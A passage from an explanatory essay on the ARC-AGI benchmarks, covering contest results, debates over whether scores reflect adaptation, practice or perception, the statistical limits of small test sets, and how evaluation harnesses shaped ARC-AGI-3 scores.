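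Tufa Labs also won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, scoring 72.56% and finishing ahead of Fields Model. The $700,000 grand prize requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and nobody claimed it. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in the organisers' standard test of commercial models, but Tufa Labs' entry had to run offline on Kaggle's machines.

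The ARC-AGI-3 work seems to have been a separate project from MindsAI. It began with StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest in August 2025 with a score of 12.58% by focusing on actions that changed the screen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Dries Smit as StochasticGoose's lead developer and Cole as "Adviser/Reviewer". By July 2026, Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) introduced the team as Benjamin Crouzier, Jeroen Cottaar, Smit, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar, without Cole or Osman.

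The team also used a different method. Its mid-2026 entry, The Duck, won the first of two interim prizes. According to ARC Prize (2026), it runs Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion weights, and treats each game as a programming problem. The model writes and runs Python code, takes an action in the game, looks at the result and repeats. When the record of the game grows too long, the system drops the oldest messages.

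Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools had hurt the model's performance, and that its gains came from better base models and from using images as well as text. The Duck adapts to a game by writing code and using the results, and ARC Prize's description doesn't mention any updates to the model's weights. The entry that won in December may have differed from this one.

TTFT would have been a more natural choice for the second-placed ARC-AGI-2 entry, because those tasks still come with demonstration pairs. Faisal credits the year's progress in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but does not name the people behind Tufa Labs' entry or describe how it worked.

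## What do the scores say about general reasoning?

ARC-AGI scores measure how many unfamiliar puzzles a system can solve, but researchers disagree about which ability they reflect. Chollet and his co-organisers think the test detects whether a system can adapt to new tasks. Critics argue that heavy practice on similar puzzles can produce the same scores. Cole and Osman think the difficulty is mainly perceptual. Each view fits some of the results. The ARC-AGI-1 private set was too small to show which is right, and the organisers have since redesigned the test twice.

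### Does the test detect adaptation?

In *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers argue that a network with fixed weights can only apply patterns it has already learned, while TTFT lets it recombine them for each task. In their comparison, program search builds deep combinations of a few simple operations, while TTFT builds much shallower combinations of the vast number of specialised functions stored in a network's weights. Their evidence is the 11% ceiling they report for transduction with fixed weights.

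MindsAI scored 18% with AIRV alone, which exceeds that ceiling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with fixed weights, also exceeded it. The organisers' own leaderboard lists it at 14% on the semi-private set when they prompted it directly for answers.

The benefit of adapting also varies a lot between networks. TTFT tripled the score of MindsAI's base model but raised the large model's score by less than half. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that BARC's score rose from 29.1% to 39.3% on the public evaluation set. Adaptation helped in all three cases, but fixed networks did not fail as completely as the organisers suggested.

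OpenAI's o3 then did well without updating its weights. It is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to an announcement by Chollet that Simon Willison (2024) reproduces. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks, but Chollet still said it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

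*ARC Prize 2025* widens the organisers' earlier account by grouping TTFT, some kinds of program search and chains of reasoning as "refinement loops", which use feedback to improve a candidate solution step by step. The wider account covers more of the successful systems, but it is harder to prove wrong because almost any system that works on a task for a while before answering now counts as adapting.

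Some successes are still hard to explain as general reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, about a short paragraph, which left little room to try out rules and reject them. The slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on the same task.

A system can score highly while adapting to each task very inefficiently. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task and ran them on the demonstration pairs to choose among them. The ARC Prize organisers estimated that a method like this would reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency, so a score is weak evidence of intelligence unless the cost is also known.

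### Practice or priors?

Chollet's definition discounts skill that comes from practice, and MindsAI trained its network on a great many examples. Cole and Osman mention that their training system loaded them in chunks of about 500,000.

They reply that pre-training supplies priors and does not merely leak memorized solutions. They add that program search needs similar priors, which its programmers supply by directing it to match inputs with outputs and to check each rule against the other pairs. Wind, for example, chose his functions after solving tasks by hand.

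This shows that program search has the same problem, but doesn't solve it for MindsAI. Chollet's formula divides by the sum of priors and experience, so counting practice as priors instead of experience doesn't change the total. The reply would work only if pre-training gave the network nothing beyond the Core Knowledge that every solver is assumed to have.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that practice gives a network more than that. They wrote programs for 100 training tasks and had a language model alter and combine them into thousands of artificial tasks. Writing more programs by hand soon stopped helping, perhaps because the existing ones already covered the important concepts, but generating more tasks from the same programs continued to help.

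Doubling the training set from 200,000 to 400,000 tasks later raised the fixed network's score from 19.3% to 29.1%. Test-time training added about the same amount, ten points. The larger set also drew on new sources, including RE-ARC, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole gain from the larger set.

The team discussed this objection in its June 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the show's summary, the participants debated whether the methods were true to the "spirit" of Chollet's measure. They had some concerns but agreed the solutions were promising and could apply to similar problems.

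Cole and Osman also predicted in that interview that improvements could take their accuracy above 50%, which happened by November. That forecast was about ARC, not AGI. Their June 2025 paper presents TTFT as a way to improve "broad perceptual reasoning" and does not claim that the system is generally intelligent.

In *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* (2025), the independent researcher Mithil Vakde makes the more radical argument that artificial tasks and hand-chosen alterations move some of the intelligence from the model to its designer. His table of systems that do this includes MindsAI, because it trains on rotated and recoloured puzzles. He considers training on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs essential, and doesn't object to test-time fine-tuning itself.

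Vakde's alternative comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data. If a program P turns each input grid into its output, a description of the task must include P and every input grid in full, and a large grid takes about 3,000 bits. But the inputs usually resemble one another, so a program F that generates both the input and output grids of pair k, F(k) = (xₖ, yₖ), can use this resemblance to shorten the description. He extends the argument to the test inputs and to the whole collection of tasks, and concludes that a system should learn from all of them together.

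He tested the idea with a small network that he trained from scratch. He reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026) that it scored 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set after an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The score fell to 20% when he trained the network on each task separately, which supports his claim that tasks share useful information.

The results gave less support to Vakde's claim about input grids. The model that scored 44% no longer trains on them, and a version that did scored about 40%. He still used rotations and recolourings, which he says he hates.

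His network got a respectable score without MindsAI's huge supply of artificial tasks, but MindsAI might still have needed them to reach 55.5%. With the usual loss of 10 to 20 points on the private set, his network would score around 24% to 34%.

### Is ARC mainly a test of perception?

Cole and Osman see ARC tasks as closer to perception than to calculation. They doubt that a fixed method for finding objects can work, because what counts as an object depends on the task. A red cell touching a blue one might be part of a single shape in one task and a separate object in another. The organiser, ARC Prize (2024), takes nearly the opposite view, calling it a misconception that ARC-AGI is a visual test and preferring to describe it as a programming test.

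Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by training copies of the same language model on the same artificial tasks, some to write a Python program and others to write the output grid. Each kind missed most of the tasks that the other solved. The pattern persisted when they retrained the models from different random starting points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

On ConceptARC, a set of ARC-like puzzles that each test a single concept, program synthesis did better at counting, while transduction, which predicts the output directly, did better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. Perception therefore seems to be the main difficulty in some tasks but not in others. On ARC's public evaluation set, program synthesis scored 38%, transduction with test-time training scored 39.3%, and combining them scored 54.4%.

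Even where transduction works, it may not resemble human perception. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many people had solved them. Their models scored higher than the average person on the hardest fifth and lower on the easiest fifth.

AlexNot provides a contrasting test of the perception thesis because it has no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it searches for programs that compress each task well. An evolutionary process improves the candidate programs, and handwritten pattern-matchers guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

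This shows that a system can solve some of the harder tasks without learned perception. Perception may still be important, since the pattern-matchers handle some of it. AlexNot combined with NVARC's neural system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which again suggests that the two approaches suit different tasks.

Public and private scores are not directly comparable, although Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, which include MindsAI's 12.64%. Wind's program scored 39% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, which he had studied while designing the program, but only about 20% on the private set. A comment under Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that he created the private tasks last and that they are more varied.

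### What could 100 tasks measure?

MindsAI's score of 55.5% has a standard error of about five points, so the team could easily have scored between 46% and 65% on another 100 tasks of the same kind.

MindsAI's two-point lead over the ARChitects depends only on the tasks that one team solved and the other missed. If there were 20 such tasks, and MindsAI solved 11 and the ARChitects 9, two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 82% of the time.

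Repeated use made the private set less reliable. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks over four competitions, and each score could reveal a little about the tasks. An entrant can also submit many versions and keep the highest score, which may be partly luck. If the scores of equally good versions had a standard deviation of two points, the highest of 20 would on average be almost four points too high.

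Brute force could also solve many of the tasks. The organisers found that the 2020 entries, which all used some form of program search, had together solved 49% of the private set. The tasks behind MindsAI's 34% in 2023 could all have been among those, but its 55.5% must include at least six that the 2020 entries had not solved. In 2024 a single brute-force entry by Agnis Liukis, who competed as alijs, reached 40%, so a score at that level does not prove that a system learned.

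### ARC-AGI-2 and a new kind of overfitting

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers removed tasks that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. They tested the tasks on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. The contest standings and the final ranking now came from separate hidden sets, so entrants could no longer tune a system to the tasks that decided the prizes. The sets were also larger, with 120 tasks each, but this improved precision only slightly. At a score of 55%, the standard error falls from 5.0 percentage points to 4.5.

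The organisers argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model can overfit even to tasks in a separate, hidden set if they are similar enough to the public ones and the model has trained on enough public data. They believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether intentionally or not.

The organisers' evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data, though the organisers could not tell how much this raised its score. Their concern about commercial models resembles the older objection to MindsAI's artificial tasks.

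### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

At each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid and a list of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. To score 100%, a system must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). This score is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a percentage of solved tasks is, because actions in a game are a form of experience.

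The scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and determines what the model remembers. The official harness originally discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the older material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

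The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, but not harnesses that developers build for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons less equal, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs.

In September 2026 the organisers published both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Their Standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks:

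| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points, probably because the model had to rederive much of what it had lost. More reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Other developers got similar gains from more elaborate systems. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent software. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, although they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

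MindsAI's score also reflects the network and the procedure together, because its base model got most of that score from AIRV and TTFT. Cole and Osman would accept this, since they treat the optimizer that updates the weights as part of the solver.

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so by this measure it learned the games more efficiently than most people. Because the measure counts only actions within a game, a near-perfect score shows that a model learned very efficiently during play, but not how much that depended on what it had learned before the test.
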